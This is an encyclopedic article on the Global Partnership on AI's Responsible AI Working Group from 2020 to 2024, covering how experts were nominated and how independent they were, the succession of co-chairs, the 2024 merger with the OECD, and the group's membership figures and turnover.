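# The GPAI Responsible AI Working Group: its co-chairs and expert members, 2020 to 2024

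## What the working group was and how its experts were chosen

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) was an international body in which governments and outside experts worked together on the responsible use of AI. Fifteen founding members launched it on 15 June 2020: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The plan grew out of a joint statement on AI that Canada and France made in June 2018, according to the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. In GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the founders announced four working groups of experts, on responsible AI, data governance, the future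 of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The responsible AI group first met on 31 July 2020, by video. GPAI worked on applied projects, producing reports, tools and datasets. It left high-level AI norms to others and did not work on national defence.

Governments sat at the top of GPAI's structure. Ministers from all member governments met once a year as the Ministerial Council, and officials from those governments met three times a year as the Executive Council. Below them, a Steering Committee included both government representatives and experts. All of GPAI's experts together formed the Multistakeholder Experts Group, which was divided by subject into four working groups. A GPAI slide from November 2020 already shows this structure (GPAI 2020).

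Two offices handled administration. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris, hosted GPAI's secretariat. The secretariat served the Council and the Steering Committee but had no part in the substance of the experts' work. CEIMIA, a centre in Montréal first called ICEMAI, planned the responsible AI group's meetings and supported its projects.

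### Members, experts and observers

The terms "Member" and "expert" come from GPAI's governing document, the *Terms of Reference* (2022), which the Council approved in revised form in Tokyo on 22 November 2022. A Member is a country, or the European Union, that the Ministerial Council has admitted to GPAI. An expert is a person whom the Executive Council has appointed to the Multistakeholder Experts Group. Experts take part as individuals, represent no country or organisation, and need not be citizens of a Member.

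A member-nominated expert is someone a Member put forward, while a self-nominated expert applied directly with a curriculum vitae and a statement of interest. Both go through the same appointment process and hold the same rights afterwards.

Observers attend meetings and may speak when the chair allows it, but take no part in decisions. International organisations can send observers for a year or for single meetings, and each working group decides whom to invite to its own meetings. The Terms also allow "external experts" to attend particular meetings to fill a gap in knowledge.

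### The rules from 2020 to 2022

The founding governments chose nearly all of the working group's first experts. The group's first annual report, *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020), lists 30 experts, each either designated by one of GPAI's 15 founding Members or recommended by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. GPAI's original Terms of Reference from 2020 no longer seem to be available online, but GPAI explained on an undated web page that Members had nominated the experts for renewable terms of one to two years, and that experts should expect to give six to eight hours a month.

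How governments chose their nominees is mostly unknown. Australia announced five in the week of the launch: Genevieve Bell, Enrico Coiera, Elanor Huntington, Toby Walsh and Paul Dalby. The Australian Department of Industry's *Australia joins global partnership on artifical intelligence* describes them as world-renowned in their fields but gives no criteria, names no selecting body and does not mention an open competition. Sadler's *Australia joins global AI partnership* lists the same five names and does not explain how they were chosen either. Poland joined in December 2020 and named two experts, but the Polish government's *Poland joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* does not explain the choice. No national call for candidates from that year is known. Some governments may have run one, but the surviving announcements make it seem more likely that ministers picked people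 they already knew of.

A year later, experts could apply directly for the first time. GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), updated that November, announced 15 places for self-nominated experts across all its working groups. Candidates sent a curriculum vitae, a form about their background and a statement of interest with evidence that their past activities fitted GPAI's values, and could add one reference letter. The centres in Montréal and Paris ran the competition, the Steering Committee made the selection, and the Council approved it. By then the term had grown to three years. GPAI assigned experts to working groups at the start of each calendar year, and the responsible AI group welcomed its self-nominated experts at its meeting of 13 January 2022, according to the timeline in GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2022).

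Some experts joined the working group through a merger, which none of the nomination rules describe. GPAI set up a subgroup on AI and the pandemic in July 2020, then merged it and its experts into the working group in February or March 2022 (the 2022 report gives both months).

The Terms of November 2022 put the system into its fullest form:

- Each Member could nominate up to three experts.
- The number of experts serving at one time could not exceed six times the number of Members.
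- Terms lasted three years, and experts could serve successive terms.
- The Steering Committee recommended candidates, the Executive Council appointed them, and the Steering Committee then assigned them to working groups, taking their own stated interests into account.
- Experts received no fee or honorarium from GPAI.

According to IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, GPAI's Members were 28 countries and the European Union when India was preparing to host the GPAI summit. At six experts per Member, the ceiling was 174 for GPAI as a whole, with no separate limit for the responsible AI group. If every Member had used all three of its nominations, governments would have nominated 87 experts, half of the maximum. The other half would have been open to self-nominated experts, which fits the instruction in the same Terms that the Council and the Steering Committee should balance government-nominated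 and self-nominated experts. Australia had five nominees in 2020, two more than the new rule would have allowed.

### How independent the experts were

GPAI maintained throughout that its experts were independent of the governments that had chosen them. The 2020 report says they "act with full independence", and GPAI's 2022 report repeats the claim and adds that it holds "irrespective of the nomination". Four kinds of rule support this claim, some more strongly than others.

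The Terms supported the rule on individual capacity. A Member could not recall its nominee during the three-year term, and it could nominate someone from another country. Even so, the Polish government introduced its two nominees as the experts "representing Poland", and one of them, Robert Kroplewski, was at the time the plenipotentiary of the country's minister of digital affairs.

In 2020, and again in GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2021), a notice at the front attributes the contents to the experts personally and distinguishes them from the views of their employers, GPAI, the OECD and the governments. The 2022 report opens with a similar notice. These disclaimers are weak evidence of independence, because they protect a government from its experts' opinions at least as much as they protect the experts, and a group that took instructions could print the same notice.

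Under GPAI's Terms of Reference, every expert leading a project had to approve its output, and the working group's experts were solely responsible for the text. They had to send drafts to the Steering Committee and the Executive Council for comment, and the full body of experts reviewed outputs before they went to the Council. This procedure gave governments no right to delete text or stop publication.

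The conflict-of-interest rules required experts to declare that they had no conflict, to avoid even the appearance of one, and to withdraw from decisions in which they had a personal stake. These rules mattered in a group that included employees of IBM, DeepMind and Thales, but they had less bearing on experts' ties to governments. The Terms do not mention loyalty to a nominating Member as a possible conflict, and the Executive Council, in which only governments voted, ruled on alleged conflicts. If the Council found against an expert, GPAI stopped inviting that person.

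Governments, however, controlled nearly everything that came before the writing. The Executive Council made the final decision on each appointment and reappointment, and could close a working group if the Steering Committee proposed it. Ministers approved each year's themes. The working group proposed its own projects, but the Steering Committee could change the plan after consulting the group, and the Executive Council had to approve each project before it went ahead.

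Governments also had influence through funding. Members paid for the secretariat, and projects depended on contributions from Members or other backers. If an outside partner offered significant funds or support for a project through one of the centres, the centre had to notify the governments in advance. An objection from a single Member was enough to stop the collaboration, whereas most GPAI decisions needed a two-thirds majority. Experts had to find their own travel funding, and GPAI suggested that they ask their countries or employers.

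The Steering Committee's makeup reduced this control somewhat. In 2021 it had five government representatives and six others, and the Terms of 2022 gave governments and experts six seats each. With all twelve seats filled, the required two-thirds majority was eight votes, so neither group could recommend a candidate or rewrite a work plan without at least two votes from the other.

It is difficult to tell from the rules how much pressure governments applied in practice. In 2020 the experts seem to have chosen their subjects fairly freely. The co-chairs asked them which subjects interested them and formed committees on drug discovery, climate, education, social media and governance. Two years later the co-chairs wrote that they had put the Council's top three priorities (climate and biodiversity, health, and human rights) "at the heart of our work". Climate and drug discovery were on both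 lists, so the governments may have been endorsing what the experts already wanted to do. Still, "full independence" is an overstatement, because the experts were free in what they wrote but depended on governments for their seats, their subjects and a good part of their budget.

### Hard cases on the rosters

The definitions are hard to apply to individual experts. From 2021 GPAI printed a country or organisation beside each expert's name, but this often cannot be the Member that nominated them.

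Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist at Umeå University in Sweden, belonged to the group from 2020. Sweden was not a founding Member, so someone else must have nominated Dignum. The roster in GPAI's 2021 report lists Dignum under "Sweden / EU", but a year later the listing is "Sweden / France". ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that Dignum co-founded, announced the appointment without mentioning a nominator. The 2022 entry for Paul Suetens of KU Leuven in Belgium reads "Belgium / European Union nominee", which suggests that the expert's place of work comes first and the nominator second. If the same pattern holds for Dignum, the rosters would show the EU as the nominator in 2021 and France in 2022. The nominator may have changed, since the rules don't forbid it, but a clerical correction seems more likely. Either way, Dignum counts as member-nominated, though it is unclear by which Member.

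The founders' joint statement in 2020 named the EU as one of the founders, with a footnote that its formal accession was still in progress. According to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2021), the member states agreed only on 15 February 2021 that the European Commission should sign the letter of intent to join. Any expert the EU designated in 2020 was therefore chosen before the EU had formally joined.

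Francesca Rossi's country mark changed from Italy in 2021 to the United States in 2022, though she stayed at IBM Research. Both countries were founding Members, and either could have nominated her. GPAI may have switched from recording who nominated her to recording where she worked, but the 2022 roster does not do this consistently. Margarita Sordo-Sanchez, at a Harvard hospital, is marked Mexico, and Peter-Paul Verbeek, at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, is marked Denmark. A count of these marks is therefore a poor guide to which governments nominated the group's members.

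Carolina Aguerre and Julie Owono joined the group on UNESCO's recommendation, and neither of the two definitions fits them. They had not applied for themselves, and they were not member-nominated, because UNESCO was never a Member. It joined the Council and the Steering Committee as an observer in December 2020, according to India Education Diary's *UNESCO joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence as observer*, and by then the experts it had recommended were already at work. The Terms of 2022 contain no third route, so an international organisation that wanted a particular person in the group would have had to persuade a Member to nominate that person or encourage the person to apply. The 2022 roster still lists UNESCO beside Owono's name, but it lists Argentina, which was not a founding member, beside Aguerre's.

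The 2022 roster lists Yuval Roitman's workplace as Israel's Ministry of Justice. The Terms allow this, since they include the public sector among the fields from which experts may come. But they omit the public sector from the groups that appointments should balance, and they reserve no expert seat on the Steering Committee for a public servant. An official can give an honest personal opinion. It is harder to see how a ministry lawyer or policy adviser would sign a recommendation that the ministry opposed, and the rule that experts represent no country does not resolve that difficulty.

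The distinction between experts and observers was also unclear. One report lists Nicolas Miailhe of The Future Society both as an observer in 2022 and as one of three co-leads of a main project, on AI and the environment, although observers had no part in decisions. The working group had hired The Future Society for its first study in 2020. GPAI's 2021 guidance allowed something similar by letting co-chairs invite observers to contribute to particular projects. The Terms of November 2022 were stricter and required at least three experts as leads for each project.

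### The OECD's rules from July 2024

GPAI's nomination system ended when GPAI merged into the OECD. Ministers discussed the merger in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024, according to the Australian Department of Industry. In its merger plan, GPAI (2024) proposed combining its experts and the OECD's existing network of AI experts into a single community. Members would nominate people at any time of year, and the secretariat could invite others to fill gaps. The plan does not mention self-nomination.

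On 17 July, the OECD (2024) published more detailed rules in the terms of reference for participants in its network. Each OECD member country may nominate up to two experts for each expert group. Business, trade unions, civil society and the internet technical community can also nominate experts. The secretariat passes the names to the co-chairs of the group concerned, who decide whether to invite them. In GPAI, the Executive Council had made this decision. The merger plan counted ten groups across the two bodies, so a country could in principle nominate up to twenty experts, compared with three under GPAI.

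These rules give countries outside the OECD a weaker claim to nominate experts. The co-chairs and the secretariat "may invite" a partner country to nominate, so a GPAI founder such as India would have to wait for an invitation. That is hard to reconcile with the merger plan, which had promised all members an equal footing. However, the rules were written for the OECD's own network, and the merged partnership was free to agree on its own working methods.

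Participants remain unpaid. They hold their places for one year at a time, and the co-chairs consider attendance before renewing them. Members and observers have nearly the same status in practice, though members may get priority when a meeting room is too small. The OECD also ties participation to a person's job. An expert who changes employer must inform the nominating body, which may keep the expert or send someone else. An expert with a conflict of interest may appoint a temporary replacement. These rules suit a delegate better than someone serving in a personal capacity, although participants must still set aside the interests of whoever secured their appointment.

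The merger plan also gave governments a say over the text of reports. A report could carry the GPAI name only after approval by the Plenary, where member governments decide by consensus. Experts who wanted to publish outside the official programme could use a separate "affiliated" brand after giving members three weeks to comment.

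## The co-chairs from 2020 to 2024

The working group had two co-chairs at a time. Canada and France picked Yoshua Bengio and Raja Chatila, who started in 2020. Catherine Régis replaced Bengio in January 2022, and Amir Banifatemi and Francesca Rossi had taken over by the time GPAI's website stopped being updated in 2024. Before Banifatemi and Rossi took over, GPAI adopted a rule that the group's own experts should elect their co-chairs.

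### What a co-chair did

Under GPAI's Terms of Reference of November 2022, co-chairs called the group's meetings and decided how confidential each would be. They also sat on the editorial committee for the annual report of GPAI's whole body of experts, and they signed the working group's own annual report. Régis described the job more fully in *Interview with Catherine Régis, the new co-chair of GPAI’s working group*, published by Mila, the AI research institute in Montréal that Bengio founded. She expected to lead plenary meetings, suggest new projects, see to the make-up of the subgroups and publicise their progress.

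Co-chairs had little formal power. The working group made decisions by a two-thirds majority, and the Terms gave co-chairs no extra vote. Project proposals then went to the Steering Committee, where co-chairs had no vote. They could attend its "extended format" meetings with all the Members, and comment if invited, but the committee made no decisions at those meetings. The experts with a vote on the committee were five stakeholder representatives and the chair of the full expert body. In 2023 that chair was Inma Martinez, according to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report 2023* (2023).

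A co-chair therefore had influence mostly in the early stages, over what went on the agenda, which ideas became proposals, and who worked on them.

### Bengio and Chatila, 2020 to January 2022

Bengio and Chatila wrote in *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work on Responsible AI* that Canada and France "invited" them to be co-chairs and that they "accepted without hesitation". They do not mention a vote or other candidates. The two governments had devised GPAI together and each hosted a support centre, so a Canadian and a French co-chair suited the partnership's origins. It is unknown how the governments chose these two people or whether the other founding Members had any say.

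Bengio was an obvious choice for Canada. He was Mila's scientific director and a professor of computer science at the Université de Montréal, and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Mila was also in the same city as the centre that would administer the group.

Chatila came from robotics. He directed a laboratory on human-machine interaction at Sorbonne University in Paris, and had earlier headed LAAS-CNRS, a large systems and robotics laboratory in Toulouse. Proceedings of the IEEE's *Raja Chatila* credits him with about 190 publications, on subjects from robot perception to AI ethics. It also names him as chair of a global initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems at the IEEE, a professional association for engineers. He therefore had the longer record in ethics as an organised field, though both co-chairs were technical researchers at universities.

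The group's first project was to catalogue existing efforts to put AI principles into practice, identify those that would gain from international cooperation, and recommend new ones. The co-chairs put the supporting study out to tender, with bids due on 20 September 2020 and results due about eleven weeks later, in December. Their longer-term aim, for 2022 or 2023, was a mechanism to bring together needs, expertise and funding for socially useful AI. Bengio and Chatila signed the annual reports of 2020 and 2021.

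### Régis and Chatila, 2022 and 2023

On 27 January 2022, Mila's *Catherine Régis coprésidera les travaux du Groupe de travail sur l'IA responsable* (2022) announced that Régis would co-chair the group until 2024. She replaced Yoshua Bengio, who stayed involved as head of the group's drug discovery project, according to the same release. The release gives no reason for the change. Bengio may have wanted to give up administration to work on a subject of his own, but that is a guess.

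Régis was a law professor at the Université de Montréal with a Canada Research Chair in health law and policy. She had belonged to the working group since it began and had helped draft the Montréal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI. From 2021 to 2023 she was also an associate vice-rector of the university, responsible for strategic planning and digital innovation, according to *Catherine Régis*, a profile by IVADO, the Montréal AI consortium she joined afterwards.

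With her appointment, the co-chairs were a lawyer and a roboticist. Régis said that her priorities were human rights and inclusion, and that she saw room for improvement in governance, diversity and equity. In 2023 the group published its first report from a project on diversity and gender equality in AI, which fits those priorities well. But human rights was also one of the Council's priorities, so the fit isn't enough to credit her with the report.

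It is unclear whether Régis was designated or elected. Mila's interview says "named", while IVADO and CIFAR's *Catherine Régis*, a profile by a Canadian research funder, both say "appointed". Another page, *Mila interviews Catherine Régis, the new co-chair of GPAI's working group*, refers to her "nomination", which is probably a slip from French, where *nomination* means appointment, rather than a reference to a candidacy. These words don't rule out a vote, because people who write biographies rarely choose them with care.

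The length of her term is somewhat better evidence. CIFAR gives it as two years, which matches Mila's end date of 2024, but the election rule that GPAI adopted ten months later provides for one-year terms. If the experts voted in January 2022, they voted under some other rule. Régis also came from the same institute and university as Bengio, and a Mila executive welcomed the news as "recognition of Québec expertise", in the English wording of *Catherine Régis to co-chair the GPAI’s Group on Responsible AI*. Her selection looks more like Canada filling a Canadian seat than an open contest, but no source settles the question.

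Régis and Chatila served together through the annual report of December 2023.

### The election rule of November 2022

The revised Terms let each working group choose its own co-chairs. Any expert assigned to the group could nominate themselves, and winning took a simple majority rather than the two-thirds needed for the group's other decisions. A co-chair served for one year and could be re-elected twice. Further terms were possible only if no other expert was willing or able to serve.

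In 2020 two governments had filled both co-chair posts by invitation. Under the new rule, the experts chose the co-chairs from among themselves. Governments had no vote, and neither Canada nor France had a reserved seat. But governments still decided who could stand, because they controlled the appointment of experts.

Régis and Chatila stayed on for a year after the rule took effect. It is not known whether the group voted to keep them or let them continue without a vote.

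### Banifatemi and Rossi, 2024

The last roster on GPAI's website, in *Working Group on Responsible AI*, lists Amir Banifatemi of XPRIZE and Francesca Rossi of IBM Research as co-chairs. It includes Régis as an ordinary expert but does not include Chatila or Bengio.

The roster is undated, but Banifatemi and Rossi most likely took over as co-chairs during 2024, probably in the first half. Régis and Chatila were still co-chairs for the report of December 2023, which is on the same web page. The page has none of the group's reports from November 2024, and according to a banner, GPAI stopped updating the site after announcing its merger with the OECD. A biography of Régis on the Science Summit's site, for a 2024 conference, already calls her an "Expert Member". Mila's *Catherine Régis Appointed Co-Director of the CAISI Research Program at CIFAR* (2024), from 12 December, still describes her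 as co-chair, most likely because it used an outdated biography, especially as CIFAR dates her time in the post to 2022–2024.

How the group chose the new pair is also undocumented. A vote seems likely because the election rule was in force by then, but no announcement or result is known. Leonardo/ISAST's *Amir Banifatemi* says he was "elected" to GPAI's full body of experts but does not explain how he became co-chair.

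Banifatemi had worked in business and innovation. He started at the European Space Agency, held executive posts at Airbus and the Paris public hospitals, managed venture capital funds and contributed to more than ten start-ups. At XPRIZE, a foundation that runs prize competitions for new technology, he led an AI contest and became chief innovation officer. According to Cognizant, the IT services company where he is now chief responsible AI officer, he also worked with the United Nations' telecommunications agency to set up the annual AI for Good summit in Geneva.

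Rossi knew GPAI much better. She had been in the working group since 2020, and an OECD profile written before mid-2022, *Francesca Rossi*, lists her as the industry representative on GPAI's Steering Committee. That seat carried a vote, which co-chairs did not automatically have. According to IBM Research's *Francesca Rossi*, she was a professor of computer science at the University of Padova for twenty years before she moved to IBM, where she leads work on AI ethics. Some of her research is on how a group can combine its members' differing preferences into one decision. She had also served on the European Commission's high-level expert group on AI.

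The term limit may explain why Chatila left, depending on when the count began, but the Terms do not cover service before November 2022. If the three years began in the summer of 2020, they would have ended in mid-2023, when Chatila was still in office. If they began in 2021, the first full calendar year, they would have ended at the close of 2023, which fits his departure well. If they began only when the rule took effect, he could have stayed until late 2025.

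Even on the best-fitting reading, the limit explains only part of what happened. Régis gave up the post at about the same time as Chatila, after only two years, in line with the term Mila had announced. The limit applied only to co-chairing, so Chatila could have stayed on as an expert, as Régis did. Chatila's absence from the roster suggests that his appointment to GPAI had ended, perhaps because a three-year term ran out or because he withdrew. Either would also have ended his time as co-chair, since only experts in the group could hold the post. The IEEE profile describes him as a "past co-chair" but gives no reason.

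The 2024 change of co-chairs was larger than the one in 2022, when Régis brought in a new discipline but kept the Canadian seat and the link to a university. Banifatemi and Rossi both came from outside academia and worked in the United States, one for a prize foundation and the other for a technology company. This ended the Canada-France pairing, though the group's administration stayed in Montréal. The election rule allowed such a result, and possibly nobody from Canada or France stood.

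Banifatemi and Rossi had little time to set a direction of their own. The December 2023 report, issued under Régis and Chatila, already contained the plans for 2024, and the merger was public by July.

### The merger and the group's last reports

Talks about the merger were already under way in the year to March 2024, when GPAI's member countries negotiated with the OECD over the future of the secretariat, according to CEIMIA's *Activity Report* (2025). In the New Delhi declaration of July 2024, GPAI (2024) credited the new model to a "Small Working Group for Future of GPAI", the secretariat and the Executive Council. The passage does not mention the expert working groups or their co-chairs.

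GPAI's merger plan gave the new partnership a Council, a Plenary, a Steering Group and a single Expert Community. The Council first met in this form in Belgrade on 4 December 2024, with 44 members, according to GPAI's summary record (2025). No formal decision to dissolve the responsible AI group seems to be public. The OECD's archived page, *Working Group on Responsible AI*, says the group's 2024 projects continued "under the previous governance of GPAI", so the group apparently finished its programme and then lapsed.

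The working group published a good deal at the end. The archive holds eleven publications dated November 2024, on subjects including gender equality, social media, pandemic forecasting and the transparency of algorithms in government. One of them compares public registers of algorithms in Chile, the European Union and the United Kingdom. None went through the government approval that the merger plan required for future reports under the GPAI name. According to a notice, the experts had planned the publications before the merger, and they do not reflect the positions of GPAI's or the OECD's members. The working group itself "agreed to declassify" GPAI's *Scaling Responsible AI Solutions* (2024), one of its last known decisions as a body.

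That project, which helps teams that have built a responsible AI system bring it into wider use, continued after the group ended. Banifatemi spoke for it in IndiaAI's *Leveraging AI Potential By Ensuring Adoption of Responsible AI*. The OECD page *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community* lists it as one of nine projects in the 2026 work plan of the support centres in Canada, France and Japan. The centres also gained standing, because the governance described in *About our work, partnerships and governance* gives them representatives on the Council alongside the ministers.

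### The former co-chairs at the OECD

Rossi has the most prominent role of the five. IBM Research names her as a co-chair of the OECD's expert group on AI futures. Emerj's *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge* reported that she and the computer scientist Stuart Russell chaired a meeting of that group around the time of the GPAI plenary in November 2024. Her OECD profile also lists her as a member of the expert group on trustworthy AI investment. Banifatemi belongs to the same two groups, according to his profile, *Amir Banifatemi*. He was among the speakers and moderators at a 2025 GPAI workshop in Tokyo, which the OECD describes in *Advancing human-centric AI*.

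Régis is in the expert group on AI risk and accountability. Her profile, *Catherine Régis*, lists her as an observer in the OECD's network, while Rossi's and Banifatemi's profiles list them as members. The profiles are undated, so they do not prove that all three still held their places in 2026. Bengio addressed the November 2024 plenary remotely, but it is unclear whether he or Chatila has joined any of the OECD's expert groups.

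## Who the experts were, in numbers and names

The working group grew from 30 experts in 2020 to 64 in 2022, then shrank to about 44 in 2023. Academics were always the majority. The table gives the figures GPAI published each year, plus a count of the last, undated roster on its website.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Last web roster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 30 | 35 | 64 | 45 people, including 2 observers | 48 |
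| Observers | 7 | 11 | 11 (12 named) | 2 | 3 |
| Countries | 17 | 20 | 25 | 26 | not given |
| Women | 40% | not given | 40% | 31% | not given |
| Academic sector, later "science" | 63% | not given | 65% | 67% | not given |
| Private sector, later "industry" | 17% | not given | 10% | 13% | not given |
| Non-profits, later "civil society" | 13% | not given | 25% | 20% | not given |
| Public sector | 7% | not given | no such label | no such label | not given |

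GPAI's totals do not always match its lists of names. For 2022, it reported 11 observers but named 12. For 2023, it reported 45 people but listed 44 experts and two observers, a total of 46. GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) shows 27 countries beside the 44 experts' names, one more than the official figure. The 2022 report puts six experts in New Zealand and two in Canada, but its list has four for each. Some people worked outside the country printed beside their name, which may explain part of the difference. In 2021, GPAI printed the list under the heading of a different working group, on data governance. None of this changes the overall picture, but a difference of a few percentage points between two years means little.

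### The pandemic subgroup

Most of the increase from 35 experts to 64 came from the merger with the subgroup on AI and the pandemic. According to GPAI's *AI & Pandemic Response Sub-Working Group Report* (2020), the subgroup had 21 members in November 2020. Thirteen were academics, three worked for companies, three in the public sector, one at a non-profit and one at an international organisation. Its co-chairs were Alice Oh, a computer scientist at KAIST in South Korea who also belonged to the working group, and Paul Suetens, an emeritus professor at KU Leuven in Belgium. Most members applied AI to medical problems such as reading scans or predicting patients' risks. Only 13 of the 21 answered the survey that the subgroup used to set its priorities.

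A year later the subgroup had 19 experts and three observers, based on the names in GPAI's *AI and Pandemic Response Working Group* (2021). All 19 experts are on the Responsible AI Working Group's 2022 list, and 18 of them were new to the group, since Oh was already a member. Kim McGrail of the University of British Columbia, one of the subgroup's observers, also joined as an expert.

The 64 experts of 2022 therefore break down as follows:

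- 34 of the 35 experts from 2021 stayed on.
- 19 people came from the pandemic subgroup.
- 11 people came from elsewhere.

Without the merger, the group would have had 45 experts in 2022, almost exactly as many as in 2023. The 2022 peak therefore seems to reflect the merger rather than steady growth.

The merger probably also made the group more technical. In 2020, GPAI counted 14 experts from technical fields and 16 from the social sciences and humanities, a category that included anthropology, economics, journalism and philosophy. GPAI published no such split for 2022, but the experts who joined from the subgroup were mostly engineers, computer scientists and medical researchers.

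### Where the experts worked

GPAI sorted its experts by employer but did not define the labels it used. There were four in 2020 (academic, private, non-profit and public) and three from 2022 (science, industry and civil society). The 2020 shares are easy to reproduce from the list if Luka Omladič's Institute of Applied Ethics in Slovenia counts as a non-profit. The list then has 19 people at universities, five at companies, four at non-profits and two at public bodies. The later shares are much harder to reproduce.

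The academics came from a wide range of fields and countries. Genevieve Bell, an anthropologist, was at the Australian National University, and Joanna Bryson worked on AI and its governance at the Hertie School in Berlin. Alistair Knott in New Zealand and Dino Pedreschi in Pisa jointly led the social media project for several years. The pandemic subgroup brought in academics such as Mario Poljak of the University of Ljubljana and Marzyeh Ghassemi of the University of Toronto.

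The five company employees in 2020 were Jack Clark of OpenAI, Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind, Francesca Rossi of IBM, David Sadek of the French defence and electronics group Thales, and Dyan Gibbens of Trumbull Unmanned, an American drone company. By 2022, the 64 people listed included eight at companies, among them Hiroaki Kitano of Sony's research laboratory and Nozha Boujemaa of IKEA. That is 12.5%, a little above the 10% that GPAI reported.

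In 2023, by contrast, GPAI's figure for industry was higher than the roster suggests. GPAI put industry at 13%, or about six people, but only three of the 44 experts are listed with a company: Rossi, Kitano and Joaquín Quiñonero of LinkedIn. GPAI may have counted bodies such as the World Economic Forum or the IEEE, the engineers' association, as industry. The published share of industry rose between 2022 and 2023, while the number of people from companies fell by more than half. The last roster lists a few more people from companies, but from less prominent ones, such as Holistic AI and Animikii Indigenous Technology.

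The civil society members included some well-known campaigners. Matthias Spielkamp ran AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that investigates automated decision-making. Wanda Muñoz came from SEHLAC, a network concerned with human security in Latin America, and Julie Owono came from Internet Sans Frontières, which defends rights online. Juliana Sakai of Transparência Brasil joined in 2022. By 2023, all of them except Sakai had left.

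The civil society share almost doubled from 13% in 2020 to 25% in 2022, but much of this rise may come from relabelling. The 2022 share amounts to 16 of 64 people, but only about six names on that year's list clearly belong to campaigning or professional associations. Adding the two people from the World Economic Forum, one from the United Nations and three from public bodies brings the number to only 12. So GPAI must have used "civil society" loosely, possibly for anyone who was neither a researcher nor in business.

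That would also explain why the public-sector label disappeared. In 2020 it covered V K Rajah, from a Singaporean advisory council on AI ethics, and Roger Taylor, from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which advised the British government. Taylor had left by 2021 and the label was gone by 2022, but that year's list still included people from state bodies. They were Rajah, Aditya Mohan of Ireland's national standards authority and Yuval Roitman of Israel's Ministry of Justice. By 2023 Rajah had left, Mohan and Roitman remained, and Mehmet Haklidir of TÜBİTAK BİLGEM, a Turkish state research centre, had joined. GPAI still reported the government share of its experts as a whole in 2023, which was 6%.

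The last roster omits Roitman and lists Sarith Felber of a "Ministry of Justice", presumably the same Israeli one. If so, one official replaced another from the same ministry, which looks more like a government filling its seat than two people serving as individuals.

Trade unions were nearly absent from the working group. GPAI's Terms of Reference name them among six backgrounds, but the group never reported what share of its members came from unions. Inese Podgaiska of the Association of Nordic Engineers came closest to being a union representative. GPAI's union officials sat mainly in the group on the future of work, which in 2022 had members from the Danish metalworkers' union and the German trade union confederation. That arrangement was sensible, but it left the responsible AI group with few people who could speak for workers.

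### The turnover of 2023

Only 26 of the 64 experts from 2022 are on the 2023 list, along with 18 others. Of the original 30 experts, 29 were still in the group in 2022, but nine remained in 2023: Raja Chatila, Catherine Régis, Ivan Bratko, Virginia Dignum, Kate Hannah, Knott, Pedreschi, Rossi and Osamu Sudo.

Who left depended heavily on when they had arrived. In 2022 the group had 47 experts who had served since 2020, either in the working group itself or in the pandemic subgroup. Only 12 of them remained in 2023. Of the 16 experts who had joined GPAI's lists later, 14 remained. (McGrail, the former observer, is the 64th. She left this group but stayed in the one on data governance.)

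This pattern suggests that the appointments from 2020 expired and most were not renewed. Terms lasted at most three years, so anyone appointed in mid-2020 would have needed a renewal by mid-2023. Resignations would probably have produced a less regular pattern.

GPAI's limit of three nominees per Member, adopted in November 2022, may have made renewals rarer. Across all four working groups, GPAI's 2022 report on its full expert body lists nine different people marked Canada and seven marked New Zealand. A year later each country had exactly three. Other countries, including Japan and the United States, stayed well above three, but this doesn't rule out the explanation because self-nominated experts did not count towards the limit. The limit very likely played some part, since the later numbers for Canada and New Zealand match it exactly.

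The 18 newcomers were less new than they look. Seven had been observers in the working group the year before:

- Amir Banifatemi, then of AI and Data Commons
- Clara Neppel of the IEEE
- Nicolas Miailhe of The Future Society
- Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University and Universitat Pompeu Fabra
- Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley
- Tom Lenaerts of the Université Libre de Bruxelles
- Vilas Dhar of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation

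Haklidir had been an observer in 2021, and Paola Ricaurte Quijano of Tecnológico de Monterrey moved from the future of work group. The remaining nine people had not been on the earlier lists. The promotions also account for most of the fall in observers, from 12 to two.

The responsible AI group kept 41% of its 2022 experts in 2023, while the data governance group kept 22 of 43, or 51%. Without the 19 experts who had arrived from the pandemic subgroup, the responsible AI group kept 23 of 45, which is also 51%. Most of the pandemic experts had come for a particular emergency, and only Kitano, Daniele Pucci and Michael O'Sullivan stayed. The group's unusually high turnover therefore came from the subgroup, and the rest was normal for GPAI that year.

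Membership changed less after 2023. The last web roster includes 37 of the 44 experts from 2023 and 11 others. Two of the 11, Anurag Agrawal and Toshiya Jitsuzumi, had been on the 2022 list but not the 2023 one. They may have left and returned, or GPAI may have omitted them by mistake, so a name missing from one year's list does not prove that the expert had left for good.

### The leading AI companies

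OpenAI and DeepMind had people in the group from the start, which was unusual for an intergovernmental body in 2020. Clark is listed under OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 and under Anthropic, which he co-founded, in 2022. He kept his place when he changed companies, as the rule that members serve as individuals would suggest. Kohli is listed under DeepMind in all three years. Facebook had a link to the group through Quiñonero in 2021, but he was at LinkedIn by 2022.

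Neither Clark nor Kohli is on the 2023 list. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and GPAI spent much of 2023 on generative AI, with a meeting for experts and governments in May and a new project on the technology's safety. But the working group on responsible AI no longer had anyone from the companies building the most capable models, unless one counts IBM, where Rossi worked.

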